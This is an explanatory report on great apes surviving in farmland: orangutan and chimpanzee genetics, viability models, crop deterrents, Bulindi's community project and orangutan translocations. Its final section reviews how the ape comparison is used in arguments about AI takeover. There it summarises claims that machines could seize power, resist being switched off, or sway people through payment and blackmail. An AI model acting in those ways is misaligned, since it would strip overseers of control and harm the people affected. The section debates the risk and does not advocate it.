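The wildlife sanctuary in the Lower Kinabatangan, one of the eastern landscapes, had about 1,100 orangutans at the time of the first survey, and their numbers had already fallen a long way. *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans* used DNA to study this earlier decline. When a population collapses, it quickly loses rare gene variants, because only a few animals carry them, while common variants survive for many generations. The Kinabatangan orangutans had lost mostly rare variants, which points to a recent collapse. The researchers concluded that recent human changes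 to the environment had caused the collapse, and that it was sharper than anyone had assumed.

The long-term mothers in small Kinabatangan fragments are therefore survivors of a population that has shrunk overall, because too few other females have raised young there or too many animals have died.

### Inbreeding in small groups

The risk of inbreeding depends less on how many apes there are than on how many breed. Geneticists express this as the effective population size, which for a group with unequal numbers of breeding males and females is approximately

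4 × breeding males × breeding females ÷ (breeding males + breeding females)

A group with six breeding females and four breeding males has an effective size of 9.6. If one male fathers all the young, that falls to 3.4. Each generation, a closed group loses a share of its genetic diversity equal to one divided by twice the effective size, or about 5% with four fathers and 15% with one. Bulindi is probably closer to the one-father case than you would expect from its headcount, because the IUCN profile lists fatherhood as unusually unequal among its males.

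Female chimpanzees can reduce the risk of inbreeding by choosing their mates. *Female chimpanzees avoid inbreeding even in the presence of substantial bisexual philopatry* reports that females do this at Ngogo, in the middle of Kibale's forest, even though many animals of both sexes stay in the community they were born in. But Ngogo had between 138 and 207 chimpanzees during the study. A daughter who stays at Bulindi has only a few adult males to choose from, and her father or brothers may be among them.

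A common rule of thumb in conservation genetics is that one breeding migrant per generation prevents most of the loss of genetic diversity. A chimpanzee generation lasts roughly 25 years, so Bulindi's two arrivals in 12 years would meet that standard if both females breed. But they do much less to replace females that die. A shortage of mothers is probably a more urgent threat to a community like this one than inbreeding, as it seems to have been at Bossou.

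Genetic damage also takes longer to appear in orangutans. The Kinabatangan study found that genetic diversity was still reasonably high after the collapse. Two copies of a genetic marker drawn at random from the population differed 74% of the time. This leaves time to reconnect the patches of forest, but it isn't evidence that the patches are safe, because most of the orangutans alive then had been born before the worst of the clearing or only one generation after it.

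Measuring effective population size directly requires more animals than a single village community has. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study in Guinea-Bissau, used DNA from 143 chimpanzees in four national parks.

### What the viability models predict

A viability model simulates a population's births and deaths over many years, with chance determining each one. Two such models for orangutans suggest that very few extra losses are enough to cause a decline. *Outcomes of orangutan wild-to-wild translocations reveal conservation and welfare risks* summarises both.

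In the first model, by Seaman and colleagues, people removed a fixed share of all orangutans by killing them or moving them elsewhere. When they removed 2%, the population fell by an average of 76% over 250 years. At 4% or more, the species became functionally extinct, with too few animals left to recover. In the second model, human-caused deaths of just 1% of orangutans were enough to wipe out populations in poorer habitat, and slightly higher losses did the same in good habitat.

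These are small numbers of animals. The invented oil palm estate with eight orangutans would lose an average of 2% of them a year if people killed or removed one every six years. The models cover whole species, so they can't predict what would happen on one estate. But a manager there could easily regard a loss that rare as harmless.

Such a decline would also be hard to notice. A fall of 76% over 250 years averages about 0.6% a year, or 8% over the 15 years between the Sabah surveys. That is well within the uncertainty of the second survey, whose interval ran from 29% below its estimate to 58% above it. Orangutans could therefore be on course to lose three-quarters of their number without any survey in a researcher's career showing a clear change.

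The predictions depend on the birth and death rates the modellers used, and nobody has measured those rates in many of the places where the apes now live. Orangutans on farmland could withstand somewhat heavier losses if eating rich crops makes them breed faster, but they could decline even if nobody kills them if more of them die young. The same uncertainty applies to Seaman and colleagues' more hopeful simulation of females in southern Sabah.

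### Has any population on farmland been shown to be viable?

No study has shown that an ape population in a forest-farm mosaic is viable. To show this, researchers would need to record births, deaths and movements for at least a generation, find that gains matched losses, and show that the population could survive epidemics and chance events. The chimpanzee community at Bossou has the longest records, and it is nearly gone. IUCN France's *Conservation of wooded hills, habitat of chimpanzees in Bossou, Guinea, West Africa* calls Bossou a rare case of people and chimpanzees living together in relative harmony for generations, but says the community's isolation poses a serious viability problem.

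Some of these populations could still last. *Disease Risk and Conservation Implications of Orangutan Translocations* argues that orangutans can live in forest patches within oil palm plantations if people do not kill them. This is reasonable for patches that are large enough and close enough together, and the evidence from mothers on the Kinabatangan supports it. It is too optimistic for an isolated patch where a female's daughters have nowhere to settle.

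The chimpanzees between Budongo and Bugoma may have the best prospects. There are roughly 300 of them, with more than 1,200 others in the forests at either end, so females from elsewhere could in principle join a community that has lost its own. Researchers have DNA profiles of 182 chimpanzees from the 2011–2013 genetic count. To find out whether females are moving in this way, they could collect dung across the same land again and see which of those animals were still alive, which females had moved, and how many of the new adults were the offspring of chimpanzees profiled earlier.

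## Measures that keep people and apes in the same landscape

An ape population on farmland can withstand so few deaths that preventing one every few years can matter. Some measures keep apes out of the crops, and others make it worthwhile for a household or company to leave trees standing and tolerate apes. Where these fail or have not been tried, people may ask for the ape to be removed.

### Guards at Budongo

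Guarding makes a field more dangerous for animals to enter. Farmers around the Budongo Forest in Uganda already guarded their crops, but for only about 15% of their time on the farm, mostly in short spells from one spot. *Deterring Crop-Foraging Wildlife* (Wallace and Hill, 2016) describes trials of more systematic guarding, along with fences, hedges and repellents. The team recorded raids in the 2006 growing season, then introduced the deterrents in 2007 and counted raids again.

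The guards worked from sunrise to sunset. They patrolled at irregular times and chased any animal they saw, but had orders not to injure it. One stretch of forest edge had a guard every day from June to September, and another had one on half the days, chosen at random each week.

| Measure | Raids on the protected field | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Guard every day | None after the first month | Raids on adjoining farms rose by 30–50% in the first two months |
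| Guard on half the days | 79% came on the guard's days off | Baboon raids did not fall |
| Net fence with bells | Two after the fence went up | Raids on adjoining fields rose from 28 to 47 over the season |
| Rope fence with chilli paste | 23 in the six weeks before, one in the six weeks after | Needs new paste every three or four days |
| Barbed wire, four strands | Maize losses fell from 405 cobs to 82 | New wire is expensive |
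| Barbed wire, three strands | Rose by 56% | Primates jumped over it |

The trial with the guard who worked half the days provides the best evidence, although it covered only one farm. The team chose his days at random, so the weather and the ripening of the maize are unlikely to explain why most raids came when he was away. Most of the other results come from comparing one season with another, and raiding can change between seasons for many reasons.

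These results are mainly for monkeys and baboons. Chimpanzees made only 16 of the 502 raids the team observed over the two seasons, too few to test whether any deterrent works on them. A guard who goes home at sunset would also miss chimpanzees that raid after dark, as those at Sebitoli do.

In interviews the following year, farmers agreed that paid guards worked, but none could afford to keep one. Eight of the 11 farmers in the trials had maintained at least some of their fences, bells or other deterrents. One farmer had relied on his hedge and mesh fence to protect his crops and used some of the time he saved to organise teams to saw timber illegally, so a measure that protects maize can still lead to apes losing forest.

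Keeping apes out of fields is safest for them where the forest still has enough food for them, as at Sebitoli. At Bulindi, keeping them out might leave them hungry or send them to a neighbour's garden.

### Noise and nets in Sumatra

The main trial of ways to reduce conflict with apes took place at Batang Serangan, where orangutans live among fruit gardens. *Evaluating the effectiveness of human–orangutan conflict mitigation strategies in Sumatra* (Campbell‐Smith, Sembiring and Linkie, 2012) covers 50 farms. Farmers tried noise deterrents on 25 farms, nets over fruit trees on ten, and neither on the 15 control farms. The researchers recorded raids for 12 months before the trial and 18 months during it.

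Raids fell significantly on the 35 farms with deterrents. They did not change significantly across the wider landscape, which is unsurprising because so few of the roughly 1,350 farms took part. Some orangutans may have moved to other farms, but a shift that small would have been hard to detect.

Nets worked better than noise. Conservation Evidence's *Use nets to keep primates out of fruit trees* reports that yields rose from 69 to 176 kilograms where farmers used nets. That is a 155% increase. Both the summary and the original paper give 61%, which seems to be the gain as a share of the later yield. Yields on the control farms fell over the same period, so a good fruit season cannot explain the gain, although ten farms is a small sample.

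Noise had a smaller effect than nets. According to Conservation Evidence's *Humans chase primates using random loud noise*, orangutans fed on crops for 69 minutes on farms with deterrents and 81 minutes on farms without them. Conservation Evidence nevertheless rates noise as "likely to be beneficial" and lists the effect of nets as unknown, partly because it had two studies of noise and only one of nets.

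Five months after the trial ended, no farmer was using nets, but 40% of those who had tried noise still used it. Campbell‐Smith and colleagues recommended developing nets that are easier to install, which suggests that the work of covering a tall fruit tree put farmers off. Farmers could also wrap sheet metal around the trunk to stop animals from climbing it, though this would presumably fail wherever an orangutan could reach the fruit from a neighbouring tree. Orangutan Republik's *Successful Conflict Mitigation Efforts Foster Coexistence between Humans and Wildlife* (2023) describes training 26 villagers in this and other methods, but does not report measurements of how well they worked.

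The trial may have changed the farmers more than the orangutans. Participants had wanted the orangutans removed, but afterwards they preferred to leave them there and protect the crops. Having someone to call may also help. In the Sumatran Orangutan Society's *When Fields and Forests Collide*, a durian grower named Brahim says he saw orangutans as pests until a conflict response team taught him ways to protect his trees. He also knew the team would come if these failed. Because a charity chose to publish his account, it illustrates how such a team could prevent a killing but is poor evidence of how often teams do so.

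### School fees, coffee and wells at Bulindi

The Bulindi Chimpanzee and Community Project, which began work in 2015, tries to make forest worth keeping and to reduce bad encounters between chimpanzees and villagers. It puts less emphasis on keeping chimpanzees out of gardens.

The project's most direct measure is to sponsor the schooling of children whose families own natural forest that the chimpanzees use. Sponsorship helps a family every year, whereas the family can sell its trees to a timber dealer only once. In 2017 Chimp Management, a company whose staff were raising money for the project, listed a year of primary school for two children at $100 and the monthly wage of a forest and chimpanzee monitor at $200. At those rates, one monitor's annual wage would cover a year of primary school for 48 children.

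The IUCN profile credits the sponsorship with a major part in saving the remaining riverside forest. That is plausible, but most of the forest had already gone by then. Loggers had also taken most of the large trees, the most valuable timber, by about 2015, so clearing might have slowed anyway. A family's incentive also weakens when its youngest child leaves school, unless the project offers something else.

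Coffee gives farmers a cash crop that chimpanzees rarely eat. Farmers usually plant it in existing gardens, whereas growing tobacco or rice often means clearing forest or wetland. Born Free's *Conservation update* reports that the robusta variety the project supplies can grow under shade trees. The bushes take two or three years to mature, so a poor household needs other income in the meantime. If coffee became very profitable, farmers might also clear forest to grow more of it. Like tobacco, coffee provides no food for chimpanzees, so it helps them only if the forest stays.

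The project also gives households fast-growing trees for woodlots, so they can cut their own timber and firewood instead of taking it from the forest. Energy-saving stoves reduce the demand for firewood. Plant-for-the-Planet's *Bulindi Chimpanzee and Community Project* reports that chimpanzees have started using the planted areas for cover and to move between patches. Similarly, other chimpanzees in the region build nests in eucalyptus. But owners plant woodlots to fell them, so the cover may last only until the harvest.

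Village wells keep people and chimpanzees apart at forest streams, one of the places where they most often meet. Villagers without a well, often children, fetch their water from these streams. A photograph published by the Bulindi Chimpanzee Conservation and Community Project shows chimpanzees on a path in front of a young woman trying to carry full water cans home. The project and its partners built the first three wells at Bulindi in 2017. Wells might also reduce the spread of infection through shared streams.

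### What stable numbers can prove

Bulindi's chimpanzee count has been steady since before the project began. This shows that about 20 chimpanzees can survive for a decade among these villages with this help, but not how many there would have been without it. To find that out, researchers would need to follow a similar chimpanzee community over the same years in a place where nobody was paying school fees or digging wells.

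The project's expansion could provide such a comparison. It began monitoring an eighth community, Kasongoire, in November 2025, according to Born Free's *What happened to Jemima and Jackie, the chimpanzees?*. If staff recorded births, deaths and forest loss in each new community for several years before offering the full programme, communities that joined late could be compared with those that joined early. The comparison would still be imperfect if the project started where people were most cooperative or the danger was greatest.

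Forest cover would be a better first measure of the sponsorship's effect than chimpanzee numbers. Chance alone can add or remove two animals in a community of 20, but satellite images could show whether families with sponsored children cleared less forest than similar families without sponsored children. IIED's *Paying local communities for ecosystem services* describes a separate scheme to pay communities in Uganda's chimpanzee corridor. From the start, the scheme's plans included surveys of a control group and an estimate of what would have happened without payments, so that others could later check the benefits.

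### Forest left inside oil palm estates

Orangutans in an oil palm estate depend on the forest the company leaves standing. In Seaman and colleagues' simulation of southern Sabah, females almost disappeared from the farmed area when forest remained only in the official reserves. Companies can add rope or timber bridges where a road or canal cuts the route between forest patches.

A company may set aside the wrong land. Steep slopes and narrow riverbanks cost it little because they are hard to plant, but they may have few fruit trees or no room for a daughter to settle near her mother. Even a good patch can lose its value if the company digs a trench around it or hunters come in from the estate roads. Its protection also depends on the owner keeping the same policy through each replanting.

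People sometimes remove orangutans from forest that is still standing. *Outcomes of orangutan wild-to-wild translocations reveal conservation and welfare risks*, which covers Indonesia from 2005 to 2022, records 107 orangutans that people captured because they were in a forest patch or another place that looked isolated. An orangutan that seems stranded to a manager may be a female who has lived there for years, or a male passing through on his way to other females. A company that sets forest aside must therefore also persuade its staff that orangutans belong there.

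### Corridors

Corridors of trees are meant to replace the lost riverside forest that young female chimpanzees once followed between communities. Born Free reports that a Bulindi female called Jemima moved between communities without a corridor. She disappeared in late 2021 with her almost three-year-old daughter, shortly after losing a newborn. Four years later, project staff found her at Kasongoire with a new infant and a juvenile they eventually identified as the daughter.

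Jemima's move shows that a female can still reach another community, even with a young daughter. It does not show how dangerous the journey is, because a female who dies on the way is much harder to find than one who joins a community that people monitor. Bulindi also lost a breeding female when she left. A planted corridor might make such journeys safer, but one that ended at a fast road or a field set with traps could lead more animals into danger. Any corridor would also need the consent of every landowner along it, since one cleared plot can leave a gap.

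### Compensation and insurance

Compensation should make a raid easier to tolerate by paying the farmer for the loss. Insurance works similarly, but farmers pay into a fund beforehand, perhaps with help from a donor or the government. Both require somebody to confirm what the animal took and to pay before the family runs short of food.

Verifying crop damage and paying for it are both difficult. In *Farmers in Buliisa / Uganda stare at losses after elephant raids* (Bategeka, 2026), farmer Robinah Bagadisa reports that elephants destroyed the maize and cassava in her two-acre garden in 2020. Rangers from the Uganda Wildlife Authority recorded the damage, but six years later she was still waiting for compensation. Elephant damage is at least easy to see, whereas an inspector would find it much harder to check how many mangoes a chimpanzee ate on a particular night.

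The prospect of payment can also affect what farmers report. In the Sumatran trial, farmers who tried deterrents consistently overestimated their losses, while the control farmers did not. Campbell‐Smith and colleagues thought that taking part might have led the first group to expect compensation. Exaggerated claims can empty a fund that pays every claim, but inspecting a small loss may cost more than the loss itself. Full payment can also remove a farmer's reason to guard the crop. If the scheme is insurance, farmers beside the forest have the most reason to join because they face the most raids, and this pushes up the premium for everyone.

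A fund could pay a village a fixed sum for each year that its forest stays standing and nobody harms an ape. Villagers would not have to prove each crop raid to receive the money, but one household could suffer most of the damage and get only a small share of the payment.

### Moving orangutans elsewhere

When an orangutan comes near crops in Indonesia, rescue teams often sedate it and move it to another forest. The translocation study found that at least 988 wild orangutans were captured to be moved in this way over 18 years. The true number is higher, because teams do not report every capture. The main reason for capture was recorded for 743 of the 988.

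| Main reason for capture | Orangutans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In or near crops or tree plantations | 513 | 69% |
| Outside large forests, for example in a forest patch | 132 | 18% |
| Illness, injury or harassment | 30 | 4% |
| In or around a village | 29 | 4% |
| Forest fire | 17 | 2% |
| Other reasons | 22 | 3% |

Of the 513 in the first row, 247 were near crops but not in them. Among the 808 captured animals with health records, 82% were healthy and fewer than 5% were starving or malnourished. The median loss of intact forest around a sample of 104 capture sites was only 3% in the year before capture.

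Little is known about what happens to orangutans after release. *Disease Risk and Conservation Implications of Orangutan Translocations* explains that radio collars do not suit orangutans' anatomy, so tracking one requires an implanted transmitter, and teams almost never monitor the wild orangutans they move. The only survival figures in the later study come from 21 animals released over two years, 14 of which observers saw at least once in ten monthly surveys. The true survival rate could be higher or lower than two-thirds, because the other seven may have moved away and some of the 14 may have died soon after they were seen.

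More is known about deaths around the time of capture and about animals that come back. Of 166 orangutans taken from oil palm plantations in one dataset, 19 (11%) died during or shortly after capture, and people had previously injured at least one of these. In a separate dataset of 26 translocations in a single year, 31% involved animals that had been moved before. Rescuers have captured one Sumatran female at least five times. One male returned to the plantation he had been taken from, where people killed him.

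### The case for leaving them

The argument for leaving orangutans where they are rests largely on how they live. A resident female knows where to find food in her range, and if she is moved, females elsewhere may attack her. Males travel, so one seen among the palms may leave without help. Teams have released more than 227 orangutans into places that already had viable populations, where the released animals compete with residents for food and may bring disease. Removing orangutans can also break the links between forest patches.

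The study estimates that translocation and killing together remove 3.3% of Kalimantan's orangutans and 11.6% of Sumatra's each year. Nearly all of this is killing, and the estimates of killing are very uncertain. Recorded captures alone came to about 0.06% a year in Kalimantan and 0.13% in Sumatra. Translocation is therefore unlikely to be driving the decline of a whole species, but it can remove all the orangutans from a particular place.

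One village area in Kalimantan lost 106 orangutans this way. Rescuers took nearly all of them over four years because the forest was fragmented and at risk from clearing and fire. They removed 76 in 2015, and 43% of the forest disappeared the following year. The rescuers may have judged the danger correctly, or people may have had less reason to protect the forest once the orangutans had gone. The timing fits both explanations, and 2015–2016 was a period of record fires.

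Whether moving an orangutan is good for it depends on how likely people are to kill it if it stays. If 11% of captures ended in death, moving an animal would improve its chances only if its risk of being killed where it was exceeded 11%, and deaths after release would raise that threshold. The local population loses the animal even if it thrives elsewhere, so rescuers can be right to move an orangutan for its own sake and still weaken the population it came from.

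The researchers accept moving an orangutan that has recovered from a serious injury caused by people, or one that cannot escape a fire or flood. They also accept relocation when people keep trying to kill or capture the animal despite efforts to enforce the law, when nobody can stop the land clearing and the orangutan has no way out, or when specialists confirm that it attacked a person unprovoked. Even then, they want it released in a nearby, well-protected forest and monitored afterward. If an orangutan merely looks thin, they want it observed from a distance for at least five days first.

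Rescue teams may not always be free to follow these rules. About a fifth of the practitioners the researchers consulted said government authorities required them to move orangutans as the first response. Farmers also threaten to kill animals that nobody takes away. *Orangutan Translocation?*, the Sumatran Orangutan Society's reply to a Guardian article on the dispute, argues that communities must be central to conservation. A rule against moving orangutans will work only if farmers who call for help get some other kind of help.

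Moving apes is extremely rare in Africa, and would probably be harder than moving orangutans. The villagers of Nyamiti have good reason to want the chimpanzees near them gone, and confirmed attacks on people would be grounds for moving an orangutan. But chimpanzees live in communities, so a team would have to catch a whole group or break it up, then find forest where resident males would not attack the newcomers.

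### Who pays for coexistence

Apes stay in these places partly because farmers bear losses they could prevent by killing the animals, and companies and landowners leave some land uncleared. Many of these people have little to spare. Meijaard and colleagues note that 21% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were undernourished in 2020, and they call for new ways to finance coexistence locally.

Much of the money for the work at Bulindi comes from far away. The IUCN profile lists a general lack of funding and government support among the site's problems. Born Free asks the public for donations of £3 a month, and water charities have helped build the wells. Green Earth, a company that develops carbon projects, helped set up tree nurseries in additional districts between September 2025 and April 2026, according to its *The Bulindi project expands its reach across Western Uganda*. Carbon projects may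 bring in more money than small donations, but trees store carbon even if chimpanzees can't reach them or eat from them. The project will have to make sure that farmers plant trees where chimpanzees need them.

Donors have little evidence about which measures work. Massingham and colleagues call for research on whether conservation projects reduce the killing of orangutans. Sherman (2025) warns in *Effectiveness, risk, and impacts of orangutan conservation interventions* that untested measures can divert money to useless or harmful work.

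Some benefits would outlast the funding. A well can keep supplying water if the village maintains it, and coffee bushes can keep producing a crop. Payments for school fees and monitors' wages would stop as soon as the funding did. A landowner could then sell the remaining trees within a season, and replacements would take decades to grow.

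## What the ape comparison has been used to argue about AI

The chimpanzees at Bulindi depend on decisions they know nothing about, such as whether a landowner sells his trees or distant donors keep paying school fees. Writers on AI safety have argued that humans could one day depend on AI in much the same way. They usually write about gorillas or chimpanzees in general, and most focus more on who holds power than on how the weaker animals live.

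### Bostrom's gorillas

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would similarly come to depend on what a machine superintelligence did. Oxford University Press repeats the comparison in its description of the book. In an earlier short essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) described a superintelligence as something that thinks far better than the best human brains in every area that matters. He linked intelligence to power on the grounds that humans owe their position to brains that let them organise complex societies and accumulate technical knowledge, while other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth.

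In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. What happens to gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.
2. Humans gained this power through their intelligence.
3. Machines could become much more intelligent than humans.
4. Such machines could gain the same kind of power over humans.
5. What happens to humans would then depend more on the machines than on humans.

This conclusion is about dependence, which can turn out well or badly. In 2009 Bostrom called it an open question whether superintelligence would make things better or worse. At both Bossou and Mabi-Yaya, people's choices mattered more than anything the chimpanzees did. Villagers at Bossou protected their chimpanzees for generations, while hunters at Mabi-Yaya nearly wiped theirs out.

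### Russell's gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) defines the gorilla problem as the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. He writes that gorillas have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them.

Russell thinks the ape comparison alone is not enough to guide decisions about AI. If people had nothing more to go on, he writes, the only plausible response would be to ban developing human-level, general-purpose AI. He dislikes that idea and doubts that a ban would work, because he puts the economic value of such AI at thousands of trillions of dollars. Much of the progress also consists of mathematical ideas worked out on whiteboards, and nobody knows in advance which ones to forbid.

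Russell therefore looks for a more specific reason why better AI might be dangerous, and finds it in the goals that people give to machines. People cannot state everything they care about, so a machine may achieve its stated goal in a way that ruins something they left out. In one of his examples, people ask a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test more drugs. A machine with almost any goal would also have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He concludes that if a superintelligent machine's goal conflicts with people's goals, the machine will prevail.

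The gorilla comparison illustrates only the part of Russell's argument about power. He needs his account of badly stated goals to explain why a powerful machine would act against people's interests.

Neither author claims that humans hate apes or that AI would hate humans. A speaker for Big Think similarly said that humans never conspired against gorillas but do not care about them enough. The evidence from farmland fits this well, since many chimpanzees in Uganda have lost hands or feet to snares that hunters set for other animals. Neither comparison indicates when such AI will arrive or shows that losing control must end in extinction.

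### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Russell has kept using the example. The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (December 2025), an interview with him, lists the gorilla problem among its topics. In 2026, according to Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he described a "loss-of-control transition", after which people would no longer have a say in what happens. Russell also said that humans might live alongside AI indefinitely, and even flourish, if developers learned to build in safety from the start. He thus treats the gorillas' position as a danger that people could still avoid.

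According to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet that humans are somewhat like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and that they control the future of life on Earth in a way that chimpanzees do not. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The ape comparison could not support that conclusion by itself, because all seven species of great ape are still alive.

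Others find the comparison hopeful. *Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a sufficiently capable AI would want to preserve humans because it would identify with them as its forerunners, somewhat as humans identify with chimpanzees. One reader replied that chimpanzees don't have many rights. The poster responded by citing Jane Goodall, the primatologist who spent her life working on chimpanzees' behalf. Another reader answered that Goodall's concern did not come from exceptional intelligence, since top mathematicians do not regularly become conservationists.

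The objection is a good one, because chimpanzees would have more defenders if intelligence reliably produced concern for apes. One reply is that humans have limited attention and a superintelligence would be able to care about more things, but that ability would not give it a reason to do so.

In a newspaper column, *Chimps can do something that AI can't*, Flam (2025) attributes the comparison's appeal to humans' tendency, as hierarchical primates, to equate high rank with dominance. People therefore readily assume that an AI that ranks above them in intelligence will dominate them. This may explain why people believe the argument, but it does not show that they are wrong. Flam herself adds that humans have nearly driven chimpanzees to extinction.

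### Culture and numbers

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace disputes the link between individual intelligence and power. She asks readers to imagine Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people built up and from the systems through which they cooperate.

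On this view, an AI only as clever as one person would gain little power from its cleverness. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann should not be expected to outdo a whole society.

Evidence from farmland supports Grace's account of human power. Farmers around Budongo often failed to notice small raids on their crops, so a chimpanzee can get the better of an individual farmer. But the farmer has wire, roads and saws that other people invented, and people far outnumber the apes, so chimpanzees may lose the forest even if they succeed in taking maize.

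Grace's objection weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to, because he also credits social organisation and accumulated knowledge, and thinks intelligence made them possible. The important question is whether AI systems could acquire the same advantages. Grace guesses that they would be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with one another.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, had made a similar objection in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published by Idle Words. He pointed out that the castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* can't build a boat, even though one of them is a brilliant professor. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that software can be in many places at once. An operator who gets more computers can run more copies of the same system, and what one copy learns can quickly pass to the others.

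MIRI illustrates the advantage with a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, or 100,000 visits in total. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of nearly 50,000 years of one doctor's experience. Learning from records is worse than learning from patients in some ways, but the calculation shows why a lone genius on an island is a bad comparison for AI.

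Grace's remaining doubt is that a person's power also depends on being able to hold a job, own property or win an election, and people could refuse AI systems these opportunities. Apes never got to decide which opportunities humans would have.

### Can the gap repeat itself?

Some writers have also used the comparison to argue about how quickly AI could advance. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar in many ways, but humans have achieved vastly more. These writers infer that a small improvement beyond human intelligence could bring another enormous jump in ability.

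Grace doubts this inference. Some differences between human and chimpanzee brains may be changes that helped humans communicate, and these may have no equivalent in machines that already use language. Even if one powerful mental ability separates humans from chimpanzees, AI researchers may not discover a similar one just as their systems reach the human level.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the comparison false in many ways. He describes the gap between chimpanzees and humans in understanding and technological competence as a step from zero to one, which cannot happen twice. Humans have symbolic language and chimpanzees do not, so no later improvement in language could repeat that step.

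This is a good reason not to expect AI to be as incomprehensible to humans as science is to chimpanzees, but a weaker reason to expect humans to stay in control. MIRI points out that small differences in technology have often given one human group a decisive advantage over another, even though both had language and culture. Human history is better evidence about whether humans would stay in control than the comparison with apes.

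### Cats, emus and gnats

Cegłowski also collected examples of a more intelligent party failing to get its way. The physicist Stephen Hawking, almost completely paralysed, could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier. Albert Einstein might have got the cat in by force, but his understanding of physics would not have helped. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus on farmland, but the birds scattered and survived.

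MIRI replies that an AI would not need a body to deal with the cat, because it could hire someone over the internet. It also argues that humans are easier to influence than cats, since people respond to arguments, payment and blackmail. On the emus, it argues that repeated encounters favour whichever side learns faster. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, for example, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

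The cat examples conflate control over a particular action with control over an animal's living conditions. A cat that refuses to enter its carrier still depends on its owner for food. Likewise, farmers at Bulindi cannot keep the chimpanzees out of their gardens, but they can decide whether to leave any forest for the chimpanzees to return to. Bostrom's argument requires only control over living conditions.

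The emus are a better example, because the soldiers did want fewer of them. But the failure of one short campaign doesn't show that the birds were safe from people. Apes are also far easier to eliminate than emus, because they breed so slowly that a few extra deaths a year can wipe out a population.

Grace also points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average IQ. She thinks humans differ enough for this to be a fair test, noting that in chess the gap between the best and worst players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

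These examples show that greater intelligence is not enough to gain power. Elephants have no growing stock of tools, and a clever employee works under the same laws as everyone else. The examples are less relevant to a large group of AI systems that could develop new technology together. Such a group would be closer to the position of humans among apes.

People also disagree about whether it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another. The journalist Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably beat humans at remembering sequences of digits, an advantage that has not protected them. Russell is right that a species can lose power without being worse at everything, though his example does not show which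 abilities matter most.

### Apes did not build humans

Russell writes that the gorilla's ancestors accidentally created the line that led to humans around ten million years ago. Unlike those ancestors, who were also the ancestors of humans, AI developers choose what to build, how to train it and whether to release it. Bostrom recognised this difference. According to the Oxford Martin School (2014), where he worked, he argued that humans have one advantage because they "get to make the first move".

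The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued, more reassuringly, that evolution gave humans a desire for status and survival but developers need not build such desires into AI. Pinker accused those who predict an AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

Russell answers that a machine can have reason to protect itself without any instinct to do so. A machine told to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it may try to prevent that. This reply is convincing for a machine that pursues only a fixed goal, but less so for other designs, and Russell himself wants developers to replace the fixed-goal approach. Grace adds that systems concerned only with the near future would have less reason to spend years accumulating power.

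The most important difference between people's position and the apes' is therefore that people design AI, but this advantage helps only if they use it well. In the 2026 conversation, Russell said that people at AI companies admit they do not know how to solve the control problem, but feel they must keep releasing better systems to stay ahead of competitors. In such a hurry, they could still design AI badly.

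### Neither gone nor in control

None of these authors bases the comparison on apes living in farmland. The nearest argument is in *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay that notes that humans benefit from bees, usually avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of mental work.) The author expects AI to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, and considers these outcomes far more likely than conquest or extermination.

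The author argues that greater ability would not by itself make AI more dangerous, because it would make humans easier to avoid as well as easier to destroy. This leaves out accidental harm, which tends to grow with ability. A bulldozer clears a chimpanzee's forest faster than an axe does, even if neither operator means to harm the chimpanzee. The author accepts that human indifference has badly damaged many rainforest species, but treats such cases as a small minority. Apes are a more worrying precedent than plankton because they live on land that people want to use.

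Apes in farmland are also a more complicated precedent than the usual story about gorillas, in which the weaker party either keeps control or loses everything. Russell's question treats supremacy and autonomy together, but these apes have lost their supremacy and kept some autonomy. Chimpanzees at Sebitoli decide to stay up late and take maize when the guards are less active. Those at Wagaisa build nests in trees that farmers planted for timber. But they have no say in whether people pave a road or cut down the forest that young females need to cross.

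Russell's claim that apes survive "only because we deign to allow it" fits the protected chimpanzees of Bossou better than those in south-western Sierra Leone, which seem to find cover in swamps that people have trouble entering or farming. Nobody needs to have allowed the Sierra Leone chimpanzees to survive. They may be living where people have not yet found a profitable use for the land, which is less secure than having a protector.

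The gorilla story also treats humans as a single actor. Around Bulindi, some landowners keep their forest while others sell the trees. Humans might similarly face many AI systems with different owners and goals. Some of those systems could be allies, but an agreement with one might not restrain the others.

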